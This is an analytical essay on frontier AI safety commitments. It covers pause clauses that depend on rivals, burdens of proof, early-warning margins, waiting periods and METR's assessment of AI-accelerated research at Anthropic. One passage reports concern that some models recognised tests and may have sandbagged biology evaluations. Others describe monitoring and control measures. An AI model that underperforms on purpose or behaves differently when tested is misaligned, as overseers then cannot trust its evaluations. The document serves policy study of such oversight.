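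"Comparable" is much harder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not specifying a level of assurance, meaning how certain it must be that its own safeguards work. Without that, a company that wants to relax can compare its list of safeguards with its rival's and count the missing items, though a few effective safeguards may protect better than many weak ones.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival also gives the least careful company a lot of influence. Suppose someone could score safeguards out of 100, and OpenAI scored 90 and a careless rival 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and keep its promise. A third developer with the same clause could drop from 80 to 45. The limit on overall risk might prevent this, particularly if OpenAI's model were more capable than the rival's. If the two models were equally capable, OpenAI could argue that criminals would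 use the rival's instead, and that argument would sound more convincing if the rival's safeguards were worse.

Missing evidence has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" a rival's carelessness before relaxing its safeguards, so it has to keep them while it doesn't know. In November 2026 OpenAI complained that it did not know whether other labs worked to comparable standards, so by its own account it could hardly have invoked the exception then. Anthropic has no duty to delay if it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Drafters who can't improve the evidence can still decide what happens when evidence is missing, and OpenAI's choice is safer.

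Google DeepMind and Meta have used looser versions of the same idea. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not say how many organisations or who would check. Meta's framework from the same month counted a model as dangerous if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's equally capable model could take Meta's below the threshold. Because this dependence on rivals was part of the definition of danger, a reader looking for an exception could easily miss it.

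### What a company can see of its rivals

A rival's public models are the most obvious evidence about it, but they can be well behind what it uses internally. Tech Trenches recounts an October 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. A competitor judging Anthropic by its public models that May would have missed about three months of progress. The gap may widen again. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and outsiders cannot see how far its internal models have advanced.

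Test scores can mislead even when both models are public. Suppose a model solves a certain task 30 percent of the time. If a tester allows five independent attempts and counts any success, the score rises to 83 percent:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A company that gives its own model five attempts at each task and compares the result with a rival's published one-attempt score would see a large lead even if the two models were identical. Testing methods do differ in this way. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts. A common measure such as perplexity would help only if both companies computed it on the same text.

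Safeguards are even harder to see. Outsiders can test one kind by trying to trick a public model into giving dangerous advice, but they can't see how a company guards its model weights, monitors its internal systems or restricts its staff. Most of what they do see comes from the companies that disclose the most. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain things that are embarrassing for the company. Rivals can't cite such a report against a developer that publishes nothing, so a candid company can look more careless than a secretive one.

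Restraint is also hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches asks how anyone would know that Anthropic delayed its training run, since no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The newsletter still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic also disclosed one of more than a month in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return could rely more safely on a prospectus than on an essay.

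### Two honest developers and no pause

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have made the same promise. Each will stop training until outside tests show that its safeguards work, provided that it is at least three months ahead of its rival or that its rival's safeguards are as good as its own. Their public models are equally good, and each has an unreleased model five months ahead of its public one. They also have the same ten safeguards, of which outsiders can see four.

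Alder's analysts know that Birch holds models back, but not for how long. They most want to avoid underestimating a competitor, so they assume seven months rather than five and conclude that Birch is two months ahead. They can see four of Birch's safeguards and guess that it has half of the other six, for a total of seven. Birch's analysts reason the same way about Alder.

| | In fact | Alder believes | Birch believes |
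|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead? | Neither | Birch, by two months | Alder, by two months |
| Safeguards in place | Ten each | Alder ten, Birch seven | Birch ten, Alder seven |
| Is a pause due? | Yes, for both | No | No |

The two companies' safeguards are equal, so both promises to stop apply, but each company concludes that its own promise does not. Neither has lied, and their estimates are all reasonable. Both would stop if they could see each other's files.

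The same error could hide a real lead. If Alder's unreleased model were nine months ahead of its public one, Alder would be four months ahead of Birch. By its own estimate it would be only two months ahead, too little to require the pause. The error can also reinforce itself. When Alder releases its next model, Birch's analysts take it as proof that Alder was hiding something and raise their estimate of what Alder is hiding now.

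If the analysts wanted to keep training, they could choose the higher figure wherever the evidence allowed a range, without inventing anything.

### The case for depending on rivals

Anthropic defends its condition by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. GovAI reports a further argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. A company that doesn't have to stop alone can be more candid about the danger.

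A conditional promise can also be an offer. If a rival knows that strong, visible safeguards would oblige Anthropic to match them, it has a reason to adopt them. An unconditional promise gives the rival no such incentive, since Anthropic would stop anyway. There seems to be some interest in such an exchange. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, says that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs.

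The strength of the first argument depends on how much influence a company loses by falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still influence others to some extent. So a company that slips from first to second place loses some influence, and its slower pace may reduce the pressure on everyone else. Falling years behind would be much worse. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to make a pause conditional on rivals when the pause would last years than when it would last weeks. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that it can tolerate a pause of weeks. A developer could promise a short pause whatever its rivals do, and make only an extension depend on them.

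The defence also doesn't justify letting a company rely on its own impression of its rivals. Someone who accepts that Alder should not stop alone can still want someone outside the company to check whether it would be the only one stopping.

### Letting somebody compare

The simplest remedy is reciprocal disclosure. Alder and Birch would give each other the same kinds of facts on the same day, such as the date and compute of their latest training runs, their scores under agreed test conditions, and a list of safeguards in a common format. An officer of each company could sign the disclosure under legal penalty for false statements, as with a prospectus. However, a company that learns it is behind may speed up, and competition authorities may dislike rivals exchanging details of unreleased products. Altman, according to Free Press Journal, thinks labs need no antitrust exemption to start reassuring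 the public, for example through independent auditors, but a direct exchange between competitors goes further than that.

A common evaluator could compare two rivals without showing either company the other's details. It could run the same tests with the same number of attempts on both companies' internal models and inspect both sets of safeguards. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so such an arrangement is plausible. But thezvi reports that the companies are not giving embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Confidentiality terms are another obstacle. Anthropic's policy bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from disclosing details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. An evaluator under similar terms at both companies might know that they were level but be barred from telling either one,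 so the contracts would have to let it disclose that one comparison.

A neutral body could go further by receiving both sides' data and applying both promises at once. For Alder and Birch, it would find ten safeguards each and announce that both pauses were due. It would not publish the figures, because learning that Alder led by four months would encourage Birch to hurry. Cryptographers have studied a version of this problem since 1982, when Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. His method keeps the figures private, but it can't stop a millionaire from entering a false one, so somebody would still have to inspect each company's data.

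The body would also need a rule for companies that refuse to take part. If Alder and Birch may treat a silent third developer as careless, that developer can release them both from their commitments by doing nothing, but if they must ignore it, it may overtake them while they are paused. One compromise is to start the pause regardless and run it for a fixed period, say 60 days. The pause would then continue only if the third developer has sent its data or the body finds from other evidence that the developer is well behind.

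## Setting the standard of proof, the safety margin and the deadline

A neutral body with both companies' files may still find the evidence inconclusive. The drafter can settle such cases in advance by choosing who must prove what, how far below the point of real danger to set the trigger, and what the developer may do while waiting for a decision.

### Showing the danger or ruling it out

Suppose testers think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A developer that promised to act once testers show the danger does not have to act yet, while one that promised to act unless testers rule the danger out must add safeguards now. The two promises differ in what lawyers call the burden of proof. The side that bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Both promises need a number, because "show" and "rule out" are vague without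 one. The table sets the thresholds at a 90 percent probability for showing the danger and 5 percent for ruling it out.

| Testers' estimate that the model is dangerous | Act once testers show the danger | Act unless testers rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No action | No action |
| 30% | No action | Action |
| 70% | No action | Action |
| 95% | Action | Action |

Ambiguous tests leave many models between 5 and 90 percent, so the direction of proof can matter more than the wording of the threshold.

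Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It did rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, so the test could still distinguish between models.

Anthropic had already delayed a release to rule the danger out. In February 2025 its safety staff warned Amodei that the forthcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says he held the model back for more tests while closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He called the decision to delay painful. After almost a week the team concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

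OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

It did so again with GPT-6 Astra, this time for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in real software without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra. This finding was preliminary, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)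 notes that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI still paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, Astra became the first model that OpenAI had formally rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

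The Astra case is good evidence for acting on doubt, because the doubt turned out to be justified. If OpenAI had waited for the formal finding, staff could have kept using the model for more than three weeks without the new controls. Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 was still unresolved nine months later, but acting on it was reasonable because the burden of the safeguards was manageable.

### What each mistake costs

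A false alarm delays the developer, and its customers lose whatever they would have done with the model in the meantime. A miss costs whatever harm the safeguards would have prevented. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, and let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. If the promised action always prevents the harm, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and not acting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when

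p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 percent. If the developer has instead promised a long pause, and pausing needlessly is 20 times as bad as the original false alarm, the cutoff rises to 20 ÷ 119, or about 17 percent. A clause can therefore require a minor action on slight evidence and a more burdensome one on stronger evidence. OpenAI did something similar with Astra when it tightened security on a preliminary result and waited for a firmer one before deciding about access.

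A low cutoff produces many false alarms by design. If a rule requires action at a 5 percent probability, about 19 of every 20 models just above that cutoff will be false alarms. If the drafter doesn't explain this at the start, staff who have seen several false alarms may decide that the rule is broken.

Outsiders can disagree with these cost estimates, particularly for disasters that have never happened. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of a limit that avoids the calculation. Companies would have to keep existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, below 1 percent a month, and outside assessors would do the estimating. A monthly limit adds up, though. A company that stayed just inside it for a year would have imposed a risk of about 11 percent:

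1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

The drafter should therefore set a limit for the whole period as well as for each month. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks this kind of regime would probably be best but concedes it would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

### When nothing can rule the danger out

A promise to act unless the danger is ruled out is useful only if some result could rule it out. Amodei made a related point, quoted in Lawfare, that an honest search for evidence of danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a week of tests was enough to rule out the danger. Later models passed most of Anthropic's quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer rule it out.

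Low scores are also becoming harder to trust. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews OpenAI's safety report on two models from November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. Results on the high-level biology tests were slightly worse, and thezvi worried that the models might be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). He doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident enough to rule it out. If a strict rule required OpenAI to rule out the danger, that uncertainty alone might be enough to trigger the rule.

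Both of these models also met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Developers rarely make their best models weaker, so once one flagship has triggered a rule of this kind, its successors probably will too. The rating no longer distinguishes new models from one another. This does little harm if the developer can sustain the promised action, because the safeguards simply become normal practice. But if the action is a pause, the developer would have to stop indefinitely, which gives it a strong reason to reinterpret the rule.

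It can do so without changing the threshold. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would continue developing only models that scored high or below after accounting for safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, and it began releasing the model two days after rating it Critical. OpenAI may well have judged that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk enough, which the 2023 framework also allowed. But readers who remembered Critical as the point where development stops would have had to follow several years of revisions to understand what the rating now required.

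A drafter can make quiet reinterpretation harder by specifying in advance which result would clear a model and by setting a deadline for confirming or withdrawing a precautionary finding. OpenAI spent 25 days on Astra, which suggests that a month is often enough. If the question is still open at the deadline, the safeguards should stay in place, and the developer should publish what it still doesn't know.

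### How early a warning has to be

Even a clear test result can come too late, because developers test their models at intervals and a model can pass a dangerous level of capability between two tests. The usual remedy is an early-warning threshold, set below the dangerous level so that action starts before a model reaches it. The gap between the two levels depends on how much models can improve before anybody acts.

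Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of the tasks its models can complete, counted in hours of a skilled person's work, and that this length doubles every four months. In the worst case, a model scores just below the threshold on the day of a test, and nobody tests again for six months. The next test gives a warning, and the reviewers then need two and a half months to decide what it means. By the time anyone acts, eight and a half months have passed, which is just over two doublings. The general formula is

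growth factor = 2^((months between checks + months of review) ÷ doubling time)

and here it gives

2^((6 + 2.5) ÷ 4) ≈ 4.4

The threshold therefore has to be at least 4.4 times lower than the dangerous level. If the danger begins with 40-hour tasks, the threshold must be set at tasks of about 9 hours. With checks every three months and a one-month review, the factor is only 2, so the threshold can be set at 20-hour tasks.

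| Months between checks | Months of review | Doubling time in months | Growth factor | Warning level if the danger begins at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.4 | 9 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 20 hours |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 19 | 2 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 6 | 0, because work stops during the review | 4 | 2.8 | 14 hours |

Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so a margin that was adequate last year can become too small if progress speeds up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 METR found Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Such measurements are contested, as the next section shows. A clause should state the doubling time it assumes and require the margin to be recalculated when that figure changes.

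The last row shows how much the default matters. If work on the model stops as soon as a test gives a warning, the model doesn't improve during the review, so the margin doesn't need to cover that period. Under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, for example, training stopped while the company analysed the risk.

A one-month review is realistic for tests that evaluators can run on a computer. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation. Laboratory trials with human participants take much longer, so a clause that relies on one needs a wider margin or a default that stops work.

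The formula assumes steady growth, but capability often jumps when a new model arrives. A drafter can allow for this by requiring a test of each new model, including partly trained versions, as well as tests at fixed dates. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to build safeguards. If that takes three months, the factor in the first row of the table rises from 4.4 to 7.3. Test error requires a still wider margin. If testers might underestimate a model's ability by half, the threshold also has to be halved.

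A wide margin can require the developer to act well before the danger would arrive. If the test catches a model just as it crosses the 9-hour level, the developer has to act up to eight and a half months early. Developers may respond by asking for a higher threshold, but testing more often is better because it shortens the delay in detecting a crossing without increasing the risk.

Triggers based on forecasts also need a safety margin. In the earlier example, removing one of the five forecasters reversed the result. A drafter who wants action at even odds could set the trigger at 40 percent. Estimates can also climb quickly between votes, so a panel that meets once a year needs a lower trigger than one that meets quarterly.

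### Carrying on until someone objects

While a review is under way, the developer either continues until someone objects or waits until someone clears the model. A developer that may continue benefits from a slow review and has little reason to hand over evidence quickly, whereas one that must wait is held up by its own delays in providing evidence.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* gives an example of what carrying on can involve. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw it fail in new ways. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This worked because staff noticed the failures in time and could reverse the decision to use the model. The company's tests before deployment had missed these failures, which suggests that a clearance would not have caught everything.

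Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 describes a different default, for models that help build other models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic waits 14 days before letting it help develop more capable ones. Amodei called this wait an experiment and said it might get longer. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which ANI describes as covering a significantly more capable model. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, says that a qualified agency could extend the legal wait and that Anthropic exempts safety work from its own wait.

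Both waiting periods end automatically. After 14 days, Anthropic may use the model even if nobody has finished testing it, and under the proposed law a company could do so after 60 days unless the agency had ordered an extension. METR's three weeks of active work on GPT-5 would have been too long for Anthropic's 14 days but would fit within the 60 days. The agency would still have to act before that period ended.

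US merger review has a better rule for when a waiting period starts. Under a model agreement that the Justice Department published in 2026, merging companies must give 14 days' written notice before closing and ordinarily cannot close until 60 days after they certify that they have handed over everything the Department requested (Mondaq, *The Antitrust Division’s Return To Targeted Second Requests*). If the Department gives timely notice that something is missing, the 60 days can start again when the companies supply it. If an AI developer's waiting period started only when evaluators had received the model and its records, the developer would gain nothing by sending them late.

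The drafter also has to decide what happens if an official doesn't decide by the deadline. The US Federal Communications Commission planned to give states and towns four months to act on applications for telecom permits, then presume that those who hadn't acted had effectively prohibited the service, according to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*. A missed deadline would therefore count against the authority. With a dangerous model, it should probably count against the developer, but an understaffed agency could then hold up harmless models for months. One compromise is to let the agency extend the wait only with a published reason and for a fixed number of days each time, and to let the developer appeal.

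The standard of proof that an objector has to meet matters just as much. ANI reports that Amodei would let authorities block a model that poses unacceptable risks, so they would have to show that the risk is unacceptable. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was much weaker. He said it would have let the government block only models that posed imminent catastrophic harm. Officials would then also have to prove that the harm was imminent, and they might be able to do so only when there was little time left to act.

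Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue in the same article that scientists don't know how to determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to making a company wait for clearance, but it applies at least as strongly to letting the company continue until someone objects, because an objector would also need to understand the danger. The objection most directly supports a longer wait or a ban that doesn't depend on anyone's assessment.

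### How much a wait delays

A wait also slows development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

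Amodei argued in September that slowing progress by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In this model, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, a year's delay would take a wait of roughly six months, and probably longer, because each day of waiting added less delay in a 60-day wait than in a 14-day one. These figures come from a single model of events that have not happened. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI reached a similar view without a model, telling TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast".

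The wait can still be worthwhile if its main purpose is to give people time to study a model before it shapes the next one. In that case it has to block internal use too, because delaying only the public release would still let the developer use the model in its own research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also points out that a thief could steal a model's weights before anyone outside the developer has used it. A deadline tied to the release date therefore often comes too late.

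### Who decides that a model "advances the frontier"

Anthropic has to decide whether each of its new models "advances the frontier" and so starts the 14-day wait. The phrase could mean that the model is better than every rival's, or only that it is better than Anthropic's previous best. Suppose Anthropic trains its best model yet, but OpenAI already has a stronger one. On the first reading, the new model doesn't advance the frontier, so Anthropic could use it immediately to improve its successors, even though it would speed up that work more than any model Anthropic had used before.

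The phrase also lets a developer proceed in small steps. Suppose a wait applies to any model that scores 20 percent higher than the one before, and the developer's models score 100, 115, 130 and 145. Each step is 15 percent or less, so no model ever has to wait, though the last scores 45 percent higher than the first. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. In the example, the model scoring 130 would have to wait because it scores 30 percent higher than the one scoring 100.

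Her draft would also make it hard to start the waiting period early. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Any version in a family of models, including one saved partway through training, could bring the whole family under the rule. The developer would make the initial judgment about whether the rule applied, but would pay a penalty if it later found it had been wrong. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would confirm or revoke that decision.

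Someone would still have to distinguish permitted research from prohibited research. A technique for making models follow instructions reliably might count as safety work, but it also makes them more useful for building their successors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the purpose of every computing job, so that auditors can check how companies separate capabilities research from everything else. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not stop a determined company from cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

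Outsiders can't check any of this if they don't know which models the rule covers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, made this complaint in October about the US government's then-unpublished framework for clearing AI models. A developer that finds its model doesn't advance the frontier should have to publish that finding and the comparison behind it. Otherwise, the only visible sign of the decision would be that no waiting period had started.

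## A disputed threshold: had AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic makes a similar judgment about its own research, because one threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy is the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point. After examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic had plausibly reached it by mid-July. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, but on different grounds. This dispute has left more public evidence than any other over a developer's trigger, even though Anthropic withheld most of what METR found most informative.

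### The threshold and what follows from crossing it

Anthropic can cross this threshold in two ways, according to the policy text quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which was the one in dispute, is to double the pace at which models improve. Anthropic counts a doubling when a single year brings the progress that "one would see in two years at baseline", subject to several conditions.

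- The baseline is both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power.
- It must seem likely that continuing the trend would speed progress up further.
- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

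The policy's earlier test relied more on arithmetic. From 2024, Anthropic measured the doubling in effective training compute. Its baseline was the average growth between early 2018 and early 2024, which it put at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). The newer definition doesn't specify a unit of progress, and half of its baseline is a guess about how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

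Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for that stage include recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks for misalignment in its models, and internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Any more demanding measures are only recommendations for the whole industry.

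Crossing the threshold can also make Anthropic's promises to delay apply to its models, but those promises still require evidence about competitors, which is the harder condition to meet.

### How Anthropic judged its earlier research thresholds

Until 2026 Anthropic also had a lower research threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic first tested for this with engineering tasks, such as making training code run faster. By the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its models were scoring near the top of those tests, and Anthropic turned to surveying its staff. The model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, describes the answers of 18 employees, mostly heavy users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Their median estimate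 of the productivity gain was twofold, and the average was more than threefold.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its judgment about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

Surveys like these are weak evidence in either direction. In a 2025 experiment, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI helps today, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

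METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

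### August: "less than a factor of 2"

In its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and reported signs that its research was accelerating (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). By then, Claude wrote a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, and the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

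Anthropic therefore relied on other indicators, which it said pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR saw the private version of the same report. Both Zinner and Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The public wording, "less than a factor of 2," would be true of 1.2 as well as 1.97, and outside readers could not tell from it which was closer. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

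METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it "plausible" that they had crossed what METR called the company's early warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

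The two sides were close on the most likely answer but differed on how much an unlikely but plausible crossing should count. Anthropic publicly addressed whether the pace of research had doubled, and said it had not. METR's answer fits the question of whether anyone could rule out a doubling. The policy did not clearly say which question Anthropic had to ask.

Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had already calculated from public data that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's total output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

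Even if Kwa is right, the question remains open, because the policy distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity. Experiments also need computing power, which AI does not increase. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' work multiplied by the square root of computing power. With computing power fixed, doubling researchers' productivity would speed progress up by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace.

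### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR measured the pace of research at Anthropic. It examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, headcount, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, METR thought the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely knew more about measuring this acceleration than anyone else at the company. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

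The central measurement in the public report uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had estimated its earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, its models would gain about 26 points a year.

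Unreleased models affect this figure. Anthropic finished training three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate in a recent system card for Haiku, a smaller Claude model, had been about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone with access only to released models would have had the lower figure or none.

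Based on everything it had seen, METR also made the broader judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

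Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. Under the square-root assumption, a 12-fold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress about 3.5 times, well above what the benchmarks show. Either the staff overestimate their gains, as the programmers did in 2025, or computing power limits research more than the illustration assumes. METR called the self-reports hard to interpret and did not base its estimate on them.

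METR named several ways in which it might be wrong, in a passage that uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. It might have overestimated the acceleration because:

- causes other than AI may have contributed more than it thought;
- the index favours tasks with checkable answers;
- Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

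It might have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen again, further automation could speed up research more, and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the most specific objection to the 1.9 figure. According to Rodriguez, Ord argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability, and that without the jump the pace rose to only about 1.4 times the old rate. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 card put an early version of Mythos 5.8 points above the old trend. Subtracting that from a year's gain of 26 points leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old rate.

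Ord's objection considerably weakens the benchmark evidence, but Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that benchmarks were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. The benchmarks were the only part of its analysis that Anthropic had not redacted.

### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

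An earlier review shows how the terms had changed. On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which covers the August report's chapter on misaligned models. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

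| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
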